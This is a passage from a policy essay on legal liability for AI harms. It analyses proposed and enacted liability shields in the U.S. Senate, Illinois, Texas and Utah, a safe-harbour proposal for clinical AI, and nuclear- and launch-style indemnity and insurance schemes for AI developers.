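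*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026) includes an invented case that works well as an example for drafting a liability shield. An 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function needs apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The prescribing information halves the dose for anyone who meets two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. A language model built into the hospital's software recommends the full dose and invents guideline text to support it. The doctor, who is short of time, approves the dose, and the patient bleeds so badly that he needs intensive care.

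Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), the patient could sue the doctor but probably not the developer. The bill makes a developer "immune from civil liability for errors" when a "learned professional" uses its product to serve a client. A learned professional is someone who holds a licence, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgement. The immunity covers any state-law claim over the error, so the doctor could not make the developer share the cost either.

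The definition of "error" covers false, fabricated or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, which is the kind of error for which a developer might be negligent. Oddly, an error that nobody could have foreseen falls outside this part of the definition, so a patient might still bring a strict liability claim over it. The developer could reply that the error falls under the other part, which covers a product's failure to do something the developer represents it can do.

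The bill also doesn't limit the immunity to claims by clients. If a licensed engineer relies on a model's faulty calculation and a balcony falls on a passer-by, the developer is immune from the passer-by's claim too. The passer-by chose neither the engineer nor the software, so she is in much the same position as the neighbour.

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. The model card describes the training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations. It must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a card with little detail would meet this standard if the whole industry published similar ones. The model specification sets out the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including the hidden prompt it receives before a user's question and the guidance for people who rate its answers in training.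 A developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason for each redaction. It must also tell professionals clearly about the product's known limitations and failure modes.

The bill does not require the model to be accurate. A developer could disclose that its model sometimes invents dosing guidelines and keep its immunity, unless selling the model in that condition was reckless. The bill relies on well-informed professionals to catch the mistakes. American drug law makes a similar assumption in the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer must warn the prescribing doctor but not the patient directly.

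Xu argues that the doctrine fits language models badly, because a doctor is less able than the developer to detect a fluent answer supported by invented evidence. That seems right only for some tasks. A doctor can check the apixaban rule in a minute, but checking a summary of 400 pages of medical records requires reading the records, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A more careful bill might grant the immunity only where the professional could realistically verify the output.

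The duty to update gives patients only limited protection. A developer has 30 days to revise its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a material failure. If it learned on 1 March that its model invents guidelines, it would have until 31 March to disclose this, and a patient hurt on 20 March could not rely on the missing disclosure to hold it liable. A patient hurt on 10 April, with the documents still unrevised, would have to prove that the missing update caused the injury, which would be hard if the doctor had never opened the model card.

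The bill would leave some pressure on the developer. The immunity doesn't apply when a patient consults the model at home, so a company that sells one model to hospitals and to the public still has a reason to fix errors that affect both. The bill also preserves claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, which would discourage a developer from lying in its documents. The start date needs correcting, because immunity for past conduct can't make anyone more careful. The immunity applies to conduct from 1 December 2025 onwards, so if Congress passed the text unchanged, it would excuse careless work that developers have already done.

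### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two safety documents. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing, so it covers the largest developers.

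A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, either by helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Crimes of negligence count, so the shield could cover harm from an AI agent that ran a chemical plant so badly that a human operator would face prosecution.

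The shield would protect a developer that was merely negligent. Suppose a company's published plan promises to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons. The company tests the model only in English, finds nothing alarming and releases it. A man who writes in Portuguese then gets the help he needs and makes 150 people seriously ill. A jury could easily find the testing careless, because a competent tester would have tried other languages too. But the company did not know about the gap, so it probably wasn't reckless, and it had followed its plan and posted both documents. The 150 victims therefore could not recover anything from it.

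If he had made 90 people ill, all of them could have sued. If each victim had damages of $2 million, a developer would owe $198 million for injuring 99 people but nothing for injuring 100. The bill does not define "serious injury", so the parties would argue at length over whether the hundredth victim was hurt badly enough. In Shavell's formula, L rises with the number of victims, then drops to zero when the harm becomes catastrophic.

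The conditions would be easy to meet. The first document, a safety and security protocol, gives a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, risk thresholds, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. It must cover "whether and how" the developer uses outside assessors, so a developer that uses none could apparently comply by saying so. The second, a transparency report, summarises the test results and the steps the developer took in response. A developer may redact trade secrets and proprietary information from either document. It need not give a reason or leave safety information in, as it would have to under the RISE Act.

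The most serious gap is in the timing. The developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a model it deploys, but on the natural reading, a developer that dismissed its monitoring team the day after release would keep its shield. Adding a few words to extend the condition to the date of injury would close this gap.

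### Ways to qualify without meeting the conditions

The bill would not require a developer to publish either document for a new model if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between it and a model the developer has already evaluated in a similar way. This spares developers from repeating the paperwork for minor updates, but the company that wants the shield makes the first judgement about whether an update is minor.

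A developer that has produced a broadly similar protocol could also qualify through either of two outside commitments.

- **European rules:** the developer agrees to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. These are in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the EU finalised in July 2025, according to PPC Land (2026).
- **Federal agreement:** the developer gives a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, and lets the government release information about evaluations of models that are already public.

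Under the European route, the developer must agree to the requirements, but the shield doesn't depend on whether it then obeys them. The federal route doesn't require the agency to find the model safe, or even to finish an evaluation. The developer must certify the agreement to the Illinois attorney general. A materially false certification would violate the Act, but the Act sets no penalty for violations.

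Another clause treats a developer as compliant if it complies with a "substantially similar" safety framework in another state. If a court found California's law similar enough, large developers that already comply with it could get the Illinois shield without doing anything new.

These routes follow an idea that OpenAI's global affairs chief had already put to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Accepting the same safety work in several jurisdictions makes sense when it spares developers from writing the same report repeatedly. It is harder to justify when the reward is freedom from lawsuits, because the EU and California did not design their rules to replace liability.

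The bill also contains a potentially serious drafting error. A developer that takes the European or federal route "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains both the two publishing conditions and the exclusion for intentional and reckless conduct. A reckless developer would argue that taking either route frees it from the exclusion. A court would probably hold that the route replaces only the publishing conditions, but citing only the two paragraphs that contain those conditions would have prevented the argument.

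Finally, the whole Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for these developers. They would lose the shield even if the federal rules didn't include one. The text doesn't cover pending cases over injuries that happened before then.

### The dispute over the Illinois bill

OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in spring 2026. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said that approaches like this reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework. Avoiding a patchwork is a reason for states to ask for the same documents, but it does not explain why a developer that supplies them should be free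 from lawsuits.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that transparency legislation should make companies accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic would have been eligible for the shield, so it was arguing against a financial benefit to itself. But it was also promoting a rival bill at the time, and it had been feuding with OpenAI over AI regulation.

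Munis interviewed two law professors who thought the bill far too generous. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped legislators write bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave developers near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

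The best argument for a shield of this kind is probably that victims would lose less than it seems, because no company could pay for the worst catastrophes anyway, and that a useful model might reach the market sooner. The point about victims does not hold near the bill's threshold, because the bill covers the largest developers, which could easily pay for $1 billion of damage. Faster release is a real benefit, but a legislature could ask for much more in return than a summary on a website.

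The shield had little political support by then. PPC Land reports that Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief from liability. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His group supported the rival bill, and a question about a complete exemption would probably draw more opposition than one about a conditional shield.

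In May, OpenAI changed its position. Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said the company had backed the bill for its coordinated approach to safety and had been silent on the safe harbour. Her account is hard to reconcile with Cunningham's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", or with the shield's central place in the bill, where the publishing duties exist only as conditions for it.

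The bill returned to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the day its last deadline expired, and the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) lists no action since. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. In July 2026, Illinois instead enacted a law requiring yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

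### Narrower defences in Texas and Utah

FPF's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that states enacted only about 9% of the AI bills it tracked that year, and most of those concerned government use of AI or state investment. The defences that passed are much narrower than SB 3444 and mainly protect companies from the state's own enforcement.

Texas's AI law, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves or others. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes two defences. A company is not liable when somebody else uses its AI in a prohibited way. It is also not liable for a violation it discovers through feedback, testing or following state guidelines, or through a risk review done while it substantially complies with a recognised risk-management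 framework.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Benesch, and the defences apply to those enforcement actions. A developer could not use them against the neighbour's negligence claim. It would rarely need them against the state either, because the law has an "intent element", as IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* notes, and few developers intend their chatbots to encourage violence. But if the defence for misuse by others applied in tort law, it would defeat the neighbour's claim completely, without requiring the developer to have taken any safety measures.

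The discovery defence is the more useful model for a drafter. It rewards a company for finding its own violations, whereas a shield that a company loses if it was reckless can reward it for not looking. But a company can qualify for the defence just by receiving feedback, so a customer's complaint might be enough. A tort version should probably require the developer to have searched for the problem and fixed it promptly.

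Texas also has a programme that lets companies test AI systems without complying with some regulations. This safe harbour is limited because the law's core prohibitions still apply to participants, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* explains.

Utah's HB 452, as enacted in 2025, gives suppliers of mental health chatbots an affirmative defence if they write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must cover matters such as testing and the involvement of licensed therapists. The defence is aimed at charges under the state's professional licensing law, so it is unlikely to help against a bereaved family's claim. Another Utah law from that year protects a company from enforcement of the state's disclosure rules if its chatbot makes clear at the start of a conversation, and throughout it, that it is not human. That condition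 is easy to meet and check, and the protection is correspondingly small.

### A presumption for clinical AI

Xu proposes a shield with far more demanding conditions than any of these. It is an academic proposal that no legislature has adopted, and Xu presents it as needing testing and consultation first. A developer would get a rebuttable presumption that its clinical AI system was not defective if it met eight standards:

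- publish how often the system gives wrong answers backed by invented evidence
- use an architecture that retrieves real documents and ties its answers to them
- keep a tamper-evident log of prompts, sources, answers and what clinicians did with them
- comply with the applicable American or European medical AI rules
- have an independent organisation test the system
- monitor it in use, with set thresholds for responding to danger signs
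- study how clinicians use it in realistic conditions
- report serious incidents and document every update

The presumption would cover only systems that make recommendations for a clinician to approve. If a system orders treatment without meaningful human review, the developer would face strict liability and could not use the safe harbour. This distinction depends on who can still prevent the injury, which makes it a better basis for a shield than the number of victims.

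The details of Xu's safe harbour need work. Xu calls all eight standards "pre-deployment", but they include monitoring and incident reporting, which a developer can't do before anyone has used the system. The retrieval requirement names a particular technology, and Xu concedes that this technology doesn't prevent a model from reasoning badly about real sources. The first standard is meant to depend eventually on public benchmarks that don't exist yet, so Xu would not make the safe harbour a complete defence until they do.

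It is also unclear how much the presumption would protect the developer in the apixaban case. Xu would shift part of the liability from the doctor to the developer if the answer was dangerously wrong and rested on fabricated evidence, and a competent clinician could not realistically have checked it. A developer that had met the eight standards would then have its liability reduced. But the invented guideline is good evidence of a defect, so it might rebut the presumption. The doctor could also have looked up the dose, so the case may fail Xu's test before the safe harbour becomes relevant.

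Xu's safeguard against doctors who approve everything could also penalise good systems. If clinicians accept more than 95% of a system's recommendations, regulators would review whether human oversight is still meaningful, and the developer could face strict liability. Xu offers the figure only as a starting point. Doctors may accept 97% of recommendations because they have stopped reading them or because 97% are right, and the acceptance rate alone can't distinguish the two. Regulators could tell which by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to a simulated workload and counting how many the doctors catch.

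## Indemnifying developers up to a cap

Unlike a shield, an indemnity leaves the injured person's claim intact and shifts the cost of damages to someone who can pay. American law has provided such indemnities for nuclear reactors since 1957 and for rocket launches since 1988. A few scholars want a version for AI developers, but no legislature has adopted one.

### The nuclear layers

In the 1950s, electric utilities were unwilling to build reactors that could do more damage than any insurer would cover. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act required each operator to buy the private insurance then available, about $60 million, and the federal government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped the operator's liability at the total, $560 million.

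In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal layer for large reactors with money from the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. If a court finds that claims may exceed this, each owner can owe another 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. Together these sources provide a little over $16 billion.

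Owners pay nothing into the industry pool until an accident happens. They then owe at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. After a severe release, the operator must give up most of its legal defences.

If claims exceed the pool, the Act commits Congress only to deciding whether to provide more money, and it doesn't say where that money would come from. The government is therefore not a guaranteed payer of last resort, though people often describe it as one. For ordinary power reactors, the 1957 indemnity has become a liability cap with a large compulsory fund underneath. The old indemnity survives for reactors under 100 megawatts, which carry no more than $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays claims above that, up to the original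 $560 million.

The reactor owners' pool has never paid a claim. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the $140 million they had available then. Cover was available by the time the governor recommended a partial evacuation, and the insurers' adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left. This is good evidence that the insurance layer pays quickly, but there is no evidence about how 95 reactor owners would behave if they had to pay for somebody else's accident.

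### One $20 billion loss under three laws

U.S. law divides the cost of space launch accidents among insurers, the government and the launch company. Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a launch company must insure against the largest loss it would probably cause to outsiders, as the Transportation Department calculates it, up to $500 million. The government pays successful claims above the insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. *Commercial Space Launches*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the government's share at up to about $2.7 billion in 2012, or roughly $4 billion today after inflation. The company is liable for anything above that limit.

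The government's layer is weaker than it looks because Congress must first appropriate the money. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) puts the word in quotation marks for this reason. The scheme is also temporary, covering only licences whose complete applications arrive by 30 September 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

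Congress passed the SAFETY Act of 2002 to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products, such as bomb scanners. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product and sets how much insurance its seller must carry. If the product fails in a terrorist attack, the Act caps the seller's liability at that amount and uses no public money.

The table assumes that each law applies to AI and that a model causes $20 billion of damage. It also assumes $500 million of insurance in every case and a nuclear pool of the present size. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

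| Who pays | Price-Anderson | Space launch | SAFETY Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responsible company's insurer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The industry pool | 15.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The federal government | 0, unless Congress votes money | 4, if Congress appropriates it | 0 |
| The responsible company, outside any pool | 0 | 15.5, if it has it | 0 |
| Nobody, so victims bear it | 3.7, unless Congress acts | Whatever the company can't pay | 19.5 |

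A company with one reactor would owe about $166 million through the pool, less than 1% of the loss, while the launch company would owe $15.5 billion. The launch design therefore gives a rich developer a much better incentive. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, the developer would have to pay $5.5 billion, just enough to make both measures A and B worth buying. A start-up with $1 billion could not pay most of the top layer, so victims of the $20 billion accident would go without $14.5 billion.

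The nuclear pool compensates victims better because many reactors share the cost. If six AI developers had to raise the same $15.8 billion, each would owe about $2.6 billion. A disaster might also frighten customers and investors, which would reduce the value of every developer in the pool just as the payments came due.

### Trout's nuclear model for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying much of the nuclear scheme to developers of the most capable models. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, so the neighbour's injuries would not qualify. A statute might define these events by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, or the people and infrastructure affected.

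After such an event, the developer would be strictly liable, though it could still argue that a claimant had wrongly caused the harm or had failed to limit it. Victims could sue only the developer, not a bank or hospital that had adapted the model. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped.

Trout wants exclusive liability largely because insurers have limited money. If ten firms might be liable for the same event, insurers have to set aside capital for ten policies. But exclusive liability also takes away a legal reason for the bank or hospital to add its own safeguards. Trout replies that the developer can usually prevent the harm more cheaply, and that this becomes truer as models act more independently. A drafter could also let the developer recover money from a careless bank after paying the victims.

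He defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. If the cap were well above the developer's assets and backed by compulsory insurance, the developer would pay more in advance than it would under unlimited liability that it could never meet. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

That argument depends on developers being able to buy insurance for an amount near the cap, and insurers don't sell nearly that much. In his later article on regulation by insurance, Trout suggests compulsory cover of about $2 billion or more. His conversations with insurers indicated that a few might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover, at 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year, and that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. By comparison, a nuclear operator with one reactor pays about $1.1 million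 a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.2%.

To get around the shortage, Trout would have developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer controlled by its customers. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies cover them jointly. He would also bar developers from using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because a captive's managers are not independent of the company whose risk they are supposed to judge. Even with a $2 billion policy from a mutual, though, a developer would be as judgment-proof as before for losses between $2 billion and a $200 billion cap.

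Strict liability has its own cost, which is duplicate insurance. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance, which covers some of the same losses as a developer's liability policy. The public pays for both, partly through higher prices. If the extra insurance cost more than the added safety was worth, strict liability could leave people worse off even if it made AI safer. This objection seems stronger for everyday injuries than for a catastrophe, where many losses would exceed whatever cover the victims had.

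### A compulsory indemnity with a surveyed price

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure losses that private insurers won't cover and require developers to buy this insurance. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how costly various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely they are.

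Experts have little reason to think hard about a government questionnaire, and developers have good reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the question is whether a disaster has at least a 1% chance of happening within five years. Respondents predict on average that 15% of the group will answer yes, and 30% do. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, so a yes earns log(0.30/0.15), which is positive, and a no earns log(0.70/0.85), which is negative. Another part rewards accurate predictions.

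This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so will expect to profit by stating it. This works only if respondents think most others are honest too. Trout would ensure that by having independent experts greatly outnumber developers.

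He would also consider ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's own fee. Its answers would then affect only its rivals, which would remove its reason to understate risk but might give it a reason to exaggerate. Colluders would face heavy fines, whistleblowers would receive modest rewards, and participants could not poll experts themselves shortly beforehand.

The scoring rule compares experts' answers with each other rather than with actual events, so experts who share a mistake about an unprecedented disaster can all score well. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

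The proposed fee may also share a fault that Trout identifies in the nuclear scheme. The old federal indemnity fee depended on a reactor's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely. Trout's sample survey question is about the danger from a model trained with a given amount of computing. A fee based on the answer would discourage large training runs, but a developer that added measure B would pay the same as one that didn't. The scheme needs individual fees, which Trout does mention. To set them, the experts would have to judge each developer's safeguards, and they would need access to the company's internal information to do so.

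### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use the fees to help fund safety research, which companies underfund because their rivals benefit from the results. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add to their contributions using a formula called Quadratic Financing. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the total.

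If four developers each give $1 million to a project, the square roots of their contributions, measured in millions of dollars, add up to 4. The project receives the square of that sum, $16 million, and the government supplies $12 million of it. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. The government therefore funds research that several companies want, without an official having to choose the projects.

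A developer could cheat by giving through four subsidiaries, or by agreeing with three rivals to support one another's favourite projects. Trout expects basic defences to be enough. But with only a handful of large developers, agreements between rivals would be easy to make and might be hard to distinguish from the cooperation the formula is supposed to encourage.

A more basic problem is that a fee equal to expected damages can pay for those damages over time only if the government keeps the money. If the government spends the fees on research, taxpayers must pay the whole sum when a disaster happens. Trout accepts that the scheme can be seen as a tax on risk, which is the more accurate description. The tax may still improve safety, but a legislature shouldn't also count the fees as a reserve for damages.

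### The 2026 blueprint

Private insurers have been seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of their requests.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, set out what insurers would need before they could return. The contributors include staff of insurers, AI companies and universities, although not all of them endorse every claim. Their "AI insurance stack" has eight parts:

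- shared data on incidents
- models of catastrophes that hit many customers at once
- safety standards
- clear policy wording
- technical tests of applicants
- pricing based on those tests
- continuous monitoring
- claims handling that establishes what went wrong

Most of this concerns ordinary losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's database. The blueprint's contributors think that, with enough cooperation, businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030. They expect private markets to struggle to cover a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions, and they consider losses above about $50 billion almost uninsurable.

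For those larger losses they sketch a tower much like the nuclear one, with ordinary insurers at the bottom, then a developer-owned mutual, and the government at the top. Catastrophe bonds could add some capacity. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

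The blueprint suggests that governments could help insurers price risk as well as pay for losses. Governments run classified tests of whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and they could give insurers summary scores. No private tester could produce the same information.

### Whether anyone can price the risk

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation, while the government's estimate was once in 20,000 years. In 1992, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked the estimates against actual events and found that the insurers' figure was closer.

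This is impressive, but it may partly reflect caution. Insurers charge more when they are uncertain, as Trout notes elsewhere, so a high premium doesn't prove that they had a good forecast. The policies also had a fixed limit, so we can learn little from their prices about the worst accidents.

Terrorism is a counterexample, because American insurers commonly included it in commercial policies at no extra charge before the September 11 attacks. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers handle known dangers reasonably well but do badly with those they have never considered. He would require them to search for new threats and model disaster scenarios.

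AI has an advantage over reactors here because people can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant, as Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. The difficulty is that AI's risks can change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so an insurer that had set a yearly premium in January would have been pricing a different risk.

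In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to do no better with AI than they did with cyberattacks. Companies seldom had to report those attacks, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames much of the surge on the pandemic and notes that cyber insurance has been profitable overall.

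Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can charge enough in total while having little idea which customers are careful. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security did little to lower them. Trout replies that even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, and so discourages reckless expansion. In the earlier example, a crude premium might stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but it would not lead the developer to add measure B to a model it had decided to release.

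### Whether the cap is a hidden subsidy

A liability cap saves a company the cost of insuring against losses above the cap, even if the government never pays anything. The Congressional Research Service records a long dispute over whether this makes Price-Anderson an unjustified subsidy. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the cap was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the limits then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000.

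The expected uncovered loss depends mostly on the chance of a very large accident. Media reports put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $90 billion. If an accident at one American reactor cost that much, the present fund would leave about $74 billion uncovered. The expected uncovered loss per reactor would be $7.4 million a year if the annual chance of such an accident were one in 10,000, but only $74,000 if it were one in a million. Estimates for AI would vary at least as much, because nobody has decades of operating records to narrow them down.

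The blueprint notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. But the government has never faced a large claim under the act, so the profit doesn't show that the fees were high enough.

Trout's point about bankruptcy is a better defence. If a company could pay only $5 billion, a cap of $16 billion takes nothing from its victims, and a compulsory fund of that size gives them more than they would otherwise get. The cap is a concession only when the company could pay more than that. Some of the largest AI developers could, which is a reason to let liability return to the company above the public layer, as launch law does.

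The government may also be providing this subsidy already. If officials would rescue a major developer or compensate disaster victims anyway, taxpayers bear the risk without collecting a fee. An explicit indemnity at least lets the government charge for the cover and set conditions. A legislature that wants to subsidise AI can do so openly by charging less than the estimated value of the cover and publishing the difference each year.

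### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would improve AI safety even if developers had to buy cover. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that did not show how customers had set up their defences, and kept the questions undemanding for fear of losing business. The insurers often lacked evidence about which defences worked. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigators' findings off the record so that plaintiffs could not obtain them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers tend to reduce their customers' liability without reducing the harm, and recommend that legislatures concentrate on compulsory reporting.

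Trout agrees about the lawyers but thinks the rest of the cyber record is improving. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have settled on some controls that every customer must have, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also notes that after American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

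Nuclear power is again his main example. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the $500 million policies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for poor results. A separate mutual insurer covers damage to the plants themselves, and its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. After one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and to the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

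Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. It is hard to tell how much insurers contributed, because the plants also answer to a government regulator that can shut them down. Similarly, factory injuries fell during years when machinery was also improving. The nuclear record supports adding insurance to strong regulation, but it can't show that insurance would be enough without it.

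The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since Trout also thinks insurers will fail without help from legislatures. He thinks the insurer should have a great deal to lose, few customers and little competition, so that it can insist on inspections and keep the benefit of its research. He also wants liability to be strict, because under negligence an insurer with a monopoly can save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Disclosure rules should make it hard to hide bad findings. A cheap, general policy that every AI company had to buy would meet almost none of these conditions.

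A public fund can create even worse moral hazard. Trout's example of the most severe case is a national fund like the one for oil spills, whose main income is a fixed tax on every barrel. It compensates victims but gives no company a reason to be more careful than its rivals. If a government indemnified AI developers for a flat fee, the effect would be the same.

Insurance also can't replace the liability it covers. Weil and Arnold made this point to California's advisers, who had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. If a shield stops victims from suing, the insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to inspect anyone. A broad shield would therefore weaken an insurance requirement in the same bill.

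### What a drafter has to decide

The attachment point is the size of loss at which the government starts to pay. In the running example, the developer needed more than $5 billion of its own at stake before it would buy both safety measures, and private insurers won't cover anything close to that. Developers therefore have to cover most of the loss below the attachment point, through their own assets, a mutual or an industry pool, and they should have to prove in advance that they can pay.

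The attachment point can also vary. Launch law recalculates the probable loss for each licence, and doing the same for AI would let the developer's share grow with a model's abilities. The method of calculation must be kept up to date, however, and GAO has at times found the launch method outdated, according to *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025).

Lawmakers must also decide who has to take part. The nuclear pool covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts. One company has designed a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, which would owe the pool nothing despite producing 462 megawatts in total. If an AI law set a threshold for each training run, developers would have a reason to divide their training in the same way. A threshold based on a company's total computing would be harder to avoid.

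The government's layer of coverage ends at the cap, and the statute should state who is liable for damage above it. The cap should also rise with prices. The $560 million limit for small reactors hasn't changed since 1957 and has lost more than 90% of its value.

Ideally, the fee would fall whenever a developer added a safeguard. Officials who can't yet tell good safeguards from bad ones could start with a crude fee based on computing power or revenue, and require specific measures separately. They should decide at the start whether to hold the money in reserve for claims or spend it as tax revenue.

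The government influences safety mostly through the conditions it attaches to an indemnity. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, and see the nuclear liability cap as a model for rewarding developers who adopt them voluntarily. The comparison is loose, because a reactor needs a licence whether or not its owner wants the cap. The Energy Department's arrangement with the contractors who run its nuclear sites is a closer precedent. The department covers their entire liability, now up to $16.6 billion per accident, but can fine them for breaking safety rules even if nobody is hurt.

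The conditions should also cover what happens after an accident. Launch law requires notice of any claim, lets the government join the defence, and requires its approval for any settlement that uses public money. Without such rules, a developer could settle generously at taxpayers' expense to keep its internal documents out of court. An AI law could also require the developer to give investigators its records before the government pays.

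The last choice is how to treat a reckless developer. Under launch law, the government does not pay for harm from a company's wilful misconduct. This protects taxpayers, but victims lose the government's layer of compensation because of something the company did. A better rule would have the government pay victims first and then sue the developer for the money, with no cap. The government would recover little from a bankrupt company, so the right to sue would mainly deter developers that still had assets to lose.

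## Setting fines and raising liability

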